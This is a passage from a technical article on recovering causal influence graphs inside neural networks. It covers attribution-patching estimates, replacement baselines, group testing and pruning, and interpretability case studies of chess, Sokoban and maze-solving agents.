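The same-stimulus mean leaks information about the direction of motion, because a connection's average current differs between rightward and leftward motion. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's response to at least six of eight clips, with every other connection held at its same-stimulus mean. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections per set. Only three of the 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the decoder, the part of the network that outputs the motion estimate. The other 13 sets could not have carried the image, so the information must have come from the replacement values. When the other connections were set to zero instead,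 no set of up to 60 connections passed the test in any of the ten models.

The same leak could occur in a game-playing agent. If the experimenter averages a unit's activation over the episode being tested, the average may reveal which side the ball was on. Averaging over other episodes avoids this, so Dhawan treats the held-out mean as the main standard.

The study's other major finding is that an estimate has to match the type of replacement, such as zero or the mean. Suppose connection A carries a current of 10.2 now and 10 on average, connection B carries 1.5 now and 0 on average, and the gradient is 1 for both. Setting the currents to zero has effects of 10.2 for A and 1.5 for B, so A seems more important. Setting them to their means has effects of 0.2 and 1.5, so B seems more important. An estimate for zeroing multiplies the gradient by the whole current, while one for mean replacement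 multiplies it by the difference between the current and its mean.

These are the results against the real effects of held-out mean replacement, averaged over the ten models and two patterns:

| Estimate | Rank correlation | AUROC | Share of the real top 20 in the estimated top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, designed for zero | 0.126 | 0.933 | 49% |
| Attribution patching, designed for the held-out mean | 0.872 | 0.970 | 66% |
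| Integrated gradients, designed for the held-out mean | 0.475 | 0.947 | 51% |

Matching the estimate to the replacement greatly improved the rank correlation, which depends on the order of all 604 connections. It hardly changed the AUROC, which here depends only on whether the 20 connections with the largest real effects rank above the other 584. Connections that matter a lot tend to rank high under either rule, but the order of the rest changes. Matching also improved the order among the connections with the largest real effects, raising their rank correlation from 0.132 to 0.783.

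The AUROC also shows how much checking remains. At 0.933, an average of 39 less important connections rank above each of the real top 20, and at 0.970 about 18 do. So a mismatched estimate can still suggest which connections to test, but it can't give their strengths.

Integrated gradients did worse than plain attribution patching here, probably because the path in Dhawan's version scaled all 604 connection classes together, while the real interventions replaced one at a time. Saturation may also have been a minor problem in this network. The result for the second pattern is less certain because six of the models responded to it only about 2 percent as strongly as to the first, and dividing by such a small response magnifies errors.

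### Different circuits in the same wiring

Dhawan also compared all 50 models by disabling whole cell types. In flies, T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion. With the output of these cells silenced, 40 models reproduced the normal response to at most two of the eight clips, but two still did so for six. Dhawan had predicted that every model would fail. The test can't show how much of the damage came from the circuit itself, because silencing these cells also removed eight of the decoder's 34 inputs.

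Another test measured T4 and T5 directly instead of using the decoder. Starting with 21 cell types, Dhawan added others one at a time until at least six of the eight subtypes of T4 and T5 recovered their direction preference. This worked within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 models. One cell type, Mi1, was in all 25 successful sets, but the other members varied. The pathways known from fly anatomy were enough in only four models.

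Differences in performance didn't explain which models succeeded, although the available performance score is poorly documented. Agents trained on the same game could differ just as much, so describing such agents in general requires mapping several of them. The comparison of estimates covered only the ten models that ranked best on this score, so its figures may not apply to the other 40.

### Random stimulation and a prior from the wiring

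Gradients are available for a simulated fly but not for a living one. For living flies, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating neurons' effects on each other from random stimulation. The experimenter drives some neurons with lasers of randomly varying strength while recording those neurons and others. The laser serves as an instrumental variable for estimating the effect of neuron X on neuron Y, meaning that it affects Y only through X and is independent of every other influence on them.

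Suppose the laser L and an unrecorded neuron Z vary independently, each with variance 1, and

$$X = 2L + Z \qquad Y = 3X + 5Z$$

The true effect of X on Y is 3. Regressing Y on X gives 4, because Z drives both. The instrumental-variable estimate uses only the variation that comes from the laser:

$$\hat w = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, L)}{\operatorname{Cov}(X, L)} = \frac{6}{2} = 3$$

Y responds one time step after X, so the method compares the laser signal at each step with Y's activity at the next. If each stimulated neuron gets a separate random signal, one recording can provide estimates for all of them, though stimulating more neurons adds noise to each estimate.

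The fly's brain has too many pairs of neurons for this to work by itself. Pospisil and colleagues simulated a brain of 121,327 neurons and found that most of the error came from pairs with no connection, for which random variation produced small false effects. Only about 0.01 percent of pairs share a synapse, so they used the connectome as a prior, an assumption that the data can overrule. The prior expects an effect $\mu$ proportional to the number of synapses, positive or negative depending on the transmitter, and zero for unconnected pairs. For one neuron driving another, the combined estimate is

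$$\hat w = \frac{S\,w_{\text{data}} + \lambda\mu}{S + \lambda}$$

$w_{\text{data}}$ is the estimate from stimulation alone, $S$ grows with the amount of data, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. If an unconnected pair has $\lambda$ = 900, $S$ = 100 and a measured effect of 0.2, the combined estimate is 0.02. With 81 times as much data and the same measured effect, the estimate rises to 0.18. With enough data, the method can therefore detect influence that is missing from the connectome, such as signaling by neuropeptides.

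In the simulations, the prior reduced the error at least tenfold. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because Pospisil and colleagues drew the simulated effects from almost the same distribution as the prior and chose settings in which the estimates converged quickly. Nobody has yet combined all the necessary recording and stimulation techniques in a fly.

With more realistic simulated neurons, the estimate converges to the Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how a small change in each neuron would affect every other neuron, given the brain's current state. Backward passes compute the same kind of table for an agent. Both methods can therefore miss the effect of a large change to a saturated unit.

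An agent's weights could serve as a stricter prior than a connectome, because if there is no weight from J to K, the direct effect is exactly zero. Suppose an image-processing layer with 32 channels of 20 × 20 positions feeds another layer through 3 × 3 filters. Each unit in the second layer receives input from at most 288 of the 12,800 units in the first, so the wiring rules out almost 98 percent of possible edges. The wiring of a fully connected layer rules out no edges, but the experimenter can still use the weights to calculate effects without any stimulation. If K is the tanh of a weighted sum, the slope from J to K is $w(1 - K^2)$, where $w$ is the weight from J to K.

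A prior is more useful for effects over several steps, where multiplying the weight matrix by itself gives a first guess at them. The prior should be weak, since influence in the well-tuned echo state network was only weakly related to its connections. Influence through the game isn't visible in the weights, so the prior also shouldn't assume that it is zero.

### Changing units in groups

When few edges exist, an experimenter can test many units in one run. Draelos, Naumann and Pearson adapted this idea from group testing, which Robert Dorfman devised to screen soldiers for syphilis, in *Online neural connectivity estimation with ensemble stimulation* (2020). Their method stimulates random groups of neurons and records which others respond. If a neuron doesn't respond, no neuron in the stimulated group has an edge to it.

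Suppose five of an agent's 500 units influence K, and each run changes a random 100 of them. About a third of the runs will change none of the five and leave K unchanged, which rules out all 100 changed units as causes. After 100 runs, on average fewer than one of the 495 irrelevant units will remain a possible cause. The same 100 runs work for every other target with similarly few causes, so they can replace the 500 runs of a single-unit sweep. The number of runs needed grows with the number of true causes times the logarithm of the number of units.

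When responses are noisy, the method has to be statistical. Draelos and colleagues tested such a version in simulations of up to tens of thousands of neurons. It finds edges but not their strengths, which require a second round of measurements. It also assumes that stimulating any one cause is enough to produce a response, even when the group contains both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. In an agent, a positive and a negative influence might cancel, and both units would be wrongly ruled out. Backup units also violate the assumption. If A and B can replace each other, changing both affects K, but changing either one alone does not, so separate runs rule out both. No remaining unit can then explain the response to changing them together, which is a useful sign of redundancy.

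Group testing saves no runs in a dense network, because almost every group has some effect. Ignoring effects below a threshold can help, but many small effects in one group may add up to more than the threshold.

### Automated pruning

Pruning starts with the whole graph and removes edges the agent doesn't need. Li and Janson describe the goal as choosing a small set of edges that preserves performance on a task, with a penalty for every edge kept. Trying every set is impossible, so ACDC, an early automated method, went through the edges one by one and removed those that barely affected the result. Its number of runs grows with the number of edges.

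Ranking the edges by their estimated effect first is much faster. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) scored all the edges of a small language model with five-step integrated gradients. They then used binary search to find how many of the top edges were needed to preserve 85 percent of the model's performance. With 30,000 edges, this takes about 15 tests. The resulting circuits contained at most 5 percent of the model's edges.

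Binary search relies on the assumption that adding edges never makes performance worse, which did not always hold for the Space Invaders network. Ranking edges by their separate effects also does little to identify which edges are sufficient together. Even when Dhawan ranked the connection classes in FlyHack by their real effects, the median model needed its top 320 of 604 to reproduce six of the eight clips.

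A pruned graph is rarely the only possible one. If either A or B can drive K, pruning removes whichever it tries first and keeps the other. When Dhawan pruned six of the successful cell-type sets, 74 to 91 percent of the connections they had added were unnecessary. But 455 of the 615 pruning steps were too close numerically to decide reliably, so another run could have kept different connections. The result also depends on the test of success. Before pruning, only two of the six sets passed when Dhawan also required the cells' response strength to be within a factor of two of normal.

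### From estimates to confirmed edges

These methods work best in combination, with real interventions having the last word:

1. Choose the outcome, the moments of play and the replacement value, and use the wiring to exclude direct edges that can't exist.
2. Estimate the remaining effects with attribution patching, using the replacement value that the later interventions will use. Add integrated gradients if many units are saturated.
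3. Test the units or edges with the largest estimates by real interventions. This removes false edges and provides exact strengths.
4. Intervene on a random sample of the others to look for effects that the estimates missed.
5. If the sample reveals large misses, test more units, starting with the type or layer where they occurred.

The sample can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for different units on the same input tend to have the same sign. They measured a small sample that included units with large and small estimates, took the median error, and added it to every estimate they hadn't checked. On a language model with 9 billion parameters, this gave an average error 17 to 26 percent lower than spending the same computing time testing more of the units with the largest estimates.

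Errors also recur from one input to the next. In a test of factual knowledge, Zhang and colleagues learned each unit's typical error from a few inputs and used it to correct the estimates on new ones. This reduced the error in the units' estimated average effects by 75 to 79 percent. An experimenter could test all units at a few moments of play and use the errors found there to correct the estimates at other moments, as long as the agent works in much the same way at both.

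Finding no misses in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. If 300 random units all have negligible effects, the experimenter can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the untested units have larger ones. Out of 10,000 units, almost 100 could still have been missed. Kramár and colleagues check all the remaining units together by patching random subsets of them and comparing the average result with and without each unit. This limits how large any missed effect could be, provided that the effects roughly add up. The effects of units that back each other up don't, so detecting those units still requires paired interventions.

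## What has been mapped in trained agents: chess, Sokoban and mazes

Researchers have traced influence inside agents much larger than the 51-connection Space Invaders network. Three well-documented cases are a chess network, recurrent agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and a maze solver. In each case, researchers first guessed what the network might compute, then tested edges that should exist if the guess was right.

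### Chess: how a later move affects the present one

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network takes in one position and outputs a probability for every legal move, so if it calculates any later moves, it has to do so in a single pass.

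The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and 24 attention heads in each layer move information between squares. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also represents later moves at the squares those moves involve.

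In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. A black pawn captures it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate on the third move, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, changing its activations at h4 should reduce the probability it gives to the knight's move, although the knight doesn't land there.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues took 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 that the network solves but a smaller, weaker version doesn't. They made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that greatly changed the stronger network's output but hardly changed the weaker one's, because an effect that appears only in the stronger network is less likely to come from a simple rule of thumb.

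They then patched activations from the altered position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the right move:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Here $p$ is the move's probability before patching and $p'$ is its probability afterward. Jenner and colleagues found that patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the landing squares of the first and third moves averaged only 0.55.

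The important square was the altered square in early layers, the third move's landing square in middle layers, and the first move's landing square in late layers. Some part of the network therefore had to carry information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

Jenner and colleagues patched each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head L12H12 had the largest average effect, and it often gave a large weight to the connection from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that one weight to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, so general damage is unlikely to explain the effect of zeroing a single one.

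They describe this head as moving information "backward in time" because it moves information about a later move to the square of an earlier one. The information still flows forward through the layers.

Another 78 heads have attention patterns that resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. Jenner and colleagues tested this only on puzzles that continue past the third move. They blocked the heads for the piece that made that move from carrying information out of its landing square, except to the square it had come from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

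A probe trained on the network's activations also identified the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The interventions show that the network uses this information, which the probe alone can't show.

### Longer look-ahead and overridden solutions

The puzzles were atypical chess positions. In 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

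*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) grouped the puzzles by which of the first three moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. When all three land on the same square, two other heads had more influence. When the three squares all differ, no single head had a strong effect, but the network may still look ahead using several heads that each contribute or can compensate for one another.

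L12H12 also contributed more in puzzles whose sequence leads to checkmate, while a neighboring head, L12H17, contributed more in longer sequences that don't. A graph averaged over all the puzzles would therefore overstate L12H12's importance in some positions and understate it in others.

Cruz found effects from the fifth move and weaker signs of the seventh. A probe identified the seventh move's landing square only slightly better than in a random network. The same heads often seem to handle similar patterns at different depths. L12H12, for instance, also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first move's.

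Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz collected 609 positions in which the network gives each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square where the third move of one line lands often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network appears to represent both lines, and information about each affects the choice between them. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

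All of these tests relied on puzzles that the network solves or on lines it was likely to play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at puzzles it gets wrong. They disabled all layers after a given point and recorded which move the network then chose. In many puzzles, the network chose the right move when cut off at an intermediate layer, but the complete network played a different one. They collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles.

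The earlier tests gave similar but somewhat weaker results on these puzzles. Zeroing the same weight in L12H12 again reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of cases, and a probe still identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy. The edge from the third move's square to the first move's square was present but did not determine the move.

The right answer involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favor safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that makes the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed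 129 that it had previously solved.

The result supports Sandmann and colleagues' explanation, but the intervention does more than stop the last layers from discarding a solution. With it, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. They didn't identify the units that produce the preference for safety, but they did narrow down the location. Just before the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately after the last attention heads, the network still solved 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

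The known graph of this network is therefore a short chain with several branches. There is strong evidence that later moves influence the present one, but the graph doesn't show how the network finds those later moves. The source of another important influence, near the output, is only roughly known.

### Sokoban: directing an agent through its plan

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Good play requires planning, but the agents in these studies are trained networks that receive neither a search program nor a model of the game.

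The agents use an architecture called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels that match the layout of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each action, and each pass is called a tick. Agents of this type solve more levels if they have to wait before their first move, which suggests that they use the extra ticks to calculate.

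Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, hypothesized that the agent stores small pieces of its plan at every square, including the direction, if any, in which it will next push a box off the square and the direction from which it will next step onto the square.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read these pieces from a layer's 32 activations at each square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Displaying their answers for all the squares produced a map of arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the arrows matched its later behavior increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks.

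A probe might detect information that the agent never uses, so they also changed the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. At each step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added a direction that pointed down the long route, until the agent or box had started along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

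| Route and type of direction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions were roughly the same size as the probes' directions. Their success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets, so merely disturbing the network was sometimes enough to change the route. The evidence is strongest in layer 3 and weakest for boxes in layer 1. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

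These live runs show that the stored plan influences behavior over a whole level, but not which units create the plan or how it spreads across the board.

### Sokoban: how channels and kernels build the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answered much of that question in another DRC agent. They found that individual channels already hold the planned directions, so reading the plan doesn't require a probe. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel at some square means that the agent will probably push a box right from there. After inspecting all 96 channels, they sorted them as follows:

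| What the channels hold | Number |
|---|---|
| Box movements in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movements in one direction | 10 |
| Movements in several directions | 29 |
| The next action, at the agent's square | 4 |
| The next action, across the whole board | 4 |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. To test whether they carry the plan from one step to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory in a group of channels and let the network recompute their activations from its other inputs, which keeps the values closer to normal than holding them at zero. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still caused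 a 41.3 percent drop.

They also edited channels during 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3 percent of the time for the box channels and 53.2 percent for the agent channels, which affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing along the directions found by probes worked 82.5 and 20.7 percent of the time, respectively. Editing the channels that spread the next action across the board worked 99.7 percent of the time. This confirms the label given to those channels but is little evidence about planning, because they come just before the output.

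Channels affect one another through small filters called kernels. Each kernel here covers a three-by-three block of squares, so applying it once can move information by only one square. Some kernels extend a planned path forward from a box, and others extend it backward from a target.

Suppose a box is in square 1 of a corridor and the target is in square 8. The agent must push the box right from squares 1 through 7. In a simplified version of the process, the "box right" channel fills in like this, with 1 for an active square:

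| Kernel applications | Sq. 1 | Sq. 2 | Sq. 3 | Sq. 4 | Sq. 5 | Sq. 6 | Sq. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two ends meet after three applications, whereas extending the path only from the box would take six. In the real agent, each of the three layers applies its kernels on every tick, and activation strengths vary.

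Other kernels continue a path around a corner by carrying activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so the plan tends to continue straight where possible. Negative contributions at walls and targets stop the plan from extending too far.

If a path reaches a dead end, the negative activation there spreads back along the path and erases it, so another path can grow. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues collected cases in which a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighboring square's activation became negative. They then forced the neighbor's activation to be positive. The planned square kept its activation in 85.1 percent of cases in channels for moves more than about ten steps away, but in only 48.9 percent in channels for nearer moves. In one large level, the same intervention made the agent plan a route straight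 through a wall.

The lower figure probably reflects competition between the short-term channels, which also reduces their activations. When two directions are active at the same square, each inhibits the other until only one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, zeroing the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels left both routes active.

Another experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues showed why the agent usually prefers short paths. They started the agent with two unfinished plans in its activations, one for a path of 13 squares and one for a path of 7. The agent chose the longer path when both plans were two squares from completion, but the shorter path when the longer plan had three squares left and the shorter one had two. So it doesn't seem to compare path lengths. In normal play, a shorter path wins because the kernels usually complete it first. An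 experimenter who recorded only the finished plan would miss this, because the choice depends on the order of events within the network.

The graph also predicted how to improve the agent. On boards much larger than those in training, the agent's plans faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, while the original failed on levels wider than 15. A larger increase could make the activations chaotic.

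Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and similar extension kernels in four more separately trained agents. They matched channels across agents by how well each channel predicted later moves. This automatic matching agreed only partly with their manual labels in the first agent, but the results suggest that DRC agents tend to learn similar solutions.

This is the most complete of the three graphs because it includes how the plan starts, grows, stops and becomes an action, but it still has gaps. The main description relies on averages over groups of the 24,576 kernels between channels in the recurrent layers. It also treats the LSTM's cell values, which are part of the agent's memory, as nearly constant, although replacing them with their means at the start of each step reduced performance by 21 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when the agent switches from one box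 to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes which plan it chooses.

### Mazes: redirecting an agent with one activation

The maze agent is simpler to study because researchers can see where it is heading. It controls a mouse that should find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere in later tests, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

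In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze-solving network with 15 image-processing layers and 3.5 million parameters. They looked at a point about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. They found 11 channels by eye that had high activations near the cheese.

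They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones recorded in another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, it changed the agent's most likely action at a fork 11 percent of the time when the location was the same and 40 percent when it was different. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information. Two cheese locations may call for the same turn, so the channels may also have mattered in the 60 percent of different-location cases where the action didn't change.

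Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went toward the part of the maze corresponding to the activation's position. An earlier blog post about the project, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes the method as reliable for targets in the upper right and less reliable elsewhere. The agent already tended to go to the upper right, so success there is weaker evidence than success in another part of the maze.

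To measure how well the edit worked across a whole maze, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the agent at every square in turn, and calculated

$$\bar p = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

where $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the correct action at each step of the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. These aren't success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the entire path only 1.3 percent of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6 percent of the time.

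The edit became less effective as the target moved away from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have other pathways by which the cheese affects its actions. That is likely, but the edits may also have been less effective because they impose a few values that the researchers tuned by hand, rather than the natural pattern that real cheese produces across all the channels. Copying the complete pattern of the 11 channels from a run with cheese at the target would distinguish between the two explanations.

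The best-supported edge runs from the 11 cheese channels to the agent's direction of movement. This edge fits two interpretations. The channels could represent a goal that the agent pursues, or only where the cheese is, with the goal located in later layers. The channels don't explain the agent's other tendency, which is to move toward the top right corner.

### Testing a hypothesis or sweeping every unit

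None of these studies produced a graph of every unit's influence on every other unit. They identified selected edges that help explain a particular behavior:

| Agent | Units the researchers changed | Best-supported influence | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Squares within layers, attention heads, single attention weights | From a later move's square to the present move's square | How the network finds later moves, and which units override them |
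| Sokoban | Directions, channels, kernels | From planned squares to their neighbors, and from the plan to the action | Unlabeled channels, and the choice between boxes |
| Maze | 11 channels in one layer, or a single activation | From the cheese channels to the direction of movement | Other routes from the cheese, and the preference for the corner |

A hypothesis makes the work manageable and the results easier to interpret. Bush and colleagues could design levels in which two plans lead to different actions. A sweep of randomly chosen moments might rarely include such cases. Jenner and colleagues could choose altered positions that were likely to involve look-ahead. A sweep would have shown that changing h4 affects g6, but not that the connection concerns a later rook move.

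The disadvantage of a hypothesis is that it also determines what the researchers leave out. The first chess study excluded puzzles that the network failed to solve, so it could not have found the late influence that overrides a correct answer. Mini and colleagues chose their 11 channels because they looked like maps of the cheese, so they would not have included a channel that stores the cheese's location in a less recognizable form.

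Checking for such channels would take relatively little computation. Replacing each of the 128 channels separately in 200 mazes takes 25,600 altered runs for one replacement value, compared with about 6.6 million for replacing each of the 32,768 activations. Neither sweep would find channels that fully compensate for each other, but the smaller one would show whether the other 117 channels have comparable effects on their own.

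The chess study was close to a sweep. Jenner and colleagues patched every square in every layer, but they recorded the effect only on the probability of the right move. Recording the activations at all later layers during the same runs would have measured the influence of one unit on another for 430,080 ordered pairs, without further interventions. Many of those effects would be indirect, and someone would still have to interpret them.

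Jenner and colleagues combined the two approaches to study L12H12. They found the head by testing all 360, without first predicting which one would matter. They then examined its attention pattern, formed a hypothesis about what it carries, and tested the hypothesis by changing a single weight.

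## Testing whether the graph is correct and whether it explains the agent

A recovered graph can be correct without explaining how the agent works, so checking its edges and judging its value as an explanation require different tests. Wang and Kording's graph of the 6502 processor shows which transistors affected which others, but nobody could work out from it how Donkey Kong runs.

### New interventions, pairs and training runs

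The most direct test of the edges is to predict the effects of interventions that were not used to build the graph. Before the sweep, the experimenter sets aside some moments of play, replacement values and combinations of units. Afterward, they use the graph to predict which units will change in runs that use them, and compare the predictions with the results.

The interventions set aside for testing should use values from parts of the unit's range that the sweep did not cover. In the paddle controller, raising $d$ from 3 to 5 did not reveal the edge to the action. Setting $d$ to 8 as a test would seem to confirm the incomplete graph, while setting it to −3 would refute it.

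If an edge was active only some of the time, the graph predicts how often it will be active. For example, if J affected K at 12 of 100 random moments in the sweep, it should affect K at about 12% of new ones. Chance alone could put the count anywhere from about 3 to 21 in another 100 moments, so only a count outside that range would be a reason to doubt the estimate.

Pairs of interventions test whether the graph includes backups. If lesioning A and B separately has no effect on K, a graph built from single lesions implies that lesioning both has no effect. A network of 500 units has 124,750 pairs, which may be too many to test, but a unit that receives input from ten others has only 45 pairs of inputs. The experimenter should use the network's weights instead of the recovered edges to choose these pairs, because units that back each other up may have no recovered edges.

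Repeating the sweep with other replacement values shows which edges depend on the value chosen. An edge that appears with resampled activations, mean activations and matched counterfactuals is more credible than one that appears only when a unit is set to zero.

The experimenter can also train the same kind of agent again from a different random start. If the second agent has a different graph, the first graph can still be correct, but the result generalizes less widely. Dhawan's 50 fly models, for example, had identical wiring but relied on different cell types. Unit numbers don't correspond across agents, so the experimenter has to compare roles, such as whether some unit that holds the ball's position influences the paddle in both agents.

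### Precision and recall

When ground truth is available, the experimenter can count the errors. Suppose a network has 20 units, which form 380 ordered pairs, and 40 of those pairs have a true edge. A sweep finds 36 edges, 30 of them real:

| | True edge | No true edge |
|---|---|---|
| Edge in the recovered graph | 30 | 6 |
| No edge in the recovered graph | 10 | 334 |

Precision is the share of recovered edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges that the sweep recovered:

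$$\text{precision} = \frac{30}{30 + 6} = 83\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{30}{30 + 10} = 75\%$$

Precision and recall are both necessary, because a graph with a single correct edge would have a precision of 100 percent but a recall of 2.5 percent. The share of pairs classified correctly is less useful, because it is 96 percent for this sweep and would still be 89 percent for a graph with no edges.

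An edge must also mean the same thing in the true graph as in the experiment. If A affects B and B affects C, a sweep with a long window will find that A affects C too. Its precision against a list of direct edges is then only two thirds, although all three influences are real.

Even a published mechanism may need conversion before anyone can use it for scoring. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used InterpBench, a set of small, partly artificial transformers with known mechanisms. The benchmark lists the important components and edges, but keeping only the listed edges can cut off signals that those components normally send. For one task, the researchers had to expand a list of 30 edges to 587 to reproduce the mechanism. They left out another task because they couldn't resolve the conversion.

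### A differentiable Atari console

Ground truth is rarely available for a trained agent, but it can be available for the game the agent plays. In June 2026, Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 as a test case for explanation methods. The console is complicated, but researchers can inspect its parts and programs and so check any claim about how the joystick affects the screen.

They wrote two independent versions, one in the programming language Julia and one in JAX, a Python library that computes gradients. They compared both with an established emulator on 64 games, giving each game a fixed series of joystick inputs. All 128 bytes of RAM and every pixel matched on every frame of every game. These inputs can't reach every situation in a game, so rare differences could remain, but major errors are unlikely.

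The comparison also exposed a fault in the established emulator. One game's demonstration mode uses uninitialized memory on the cartridge as a source of random numbers. The emulator filled that memory according to the current time instead of the random seed, so the picture differed between runs with the same seed. The difference did not show up in the console's RAM. In a sweep of that game, every unit would have seemed to affect the screen. Repeating the baseline run and comparing pixels as well as RAM would have revealed the problem.

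The new versions run the games exactly, but also provide gradients where an ordinary program has none. For example, they write the reading of byte $a$ from memory $r$ as a sum over all addresses:

$$r_a = \sum_i [i = a]\, r_i$$

The bracket is 1 for the requested address and 0 for the others. The result is the same as an ordinary read, but it now has a gradient, which is 1 for the byte at that address and 0 for the rest. When the program must either jump to another instruction or continue, the backward pass replaces this yes-or-no choice with a smooth curve:

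$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha z}}$$

Here $z$ is positive if the program jumps and negative if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ determines how steep the curve is. The game still makes the exact choice. Maier and colleagues call the results surrogate gradients because they describe the smoothed version of the console. Their size depends on the smoothing. At $z = 0.25$, the slope is 0.47 when $\alpha = 2$, 0.89 when $\alpha = 6$ and 0.13 when $\alpha = 20$.

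A gradient can wrongly suggest that an input has no effect. In a test on Space Invaders, the gradient from the joystick to the screen was exactly zero, even though the joystick moves the player's cannon. The gradient was zero because the cannon's column is a whole number, so a tiny change in position leaves the cannon in the same column, although a larger change would move it.

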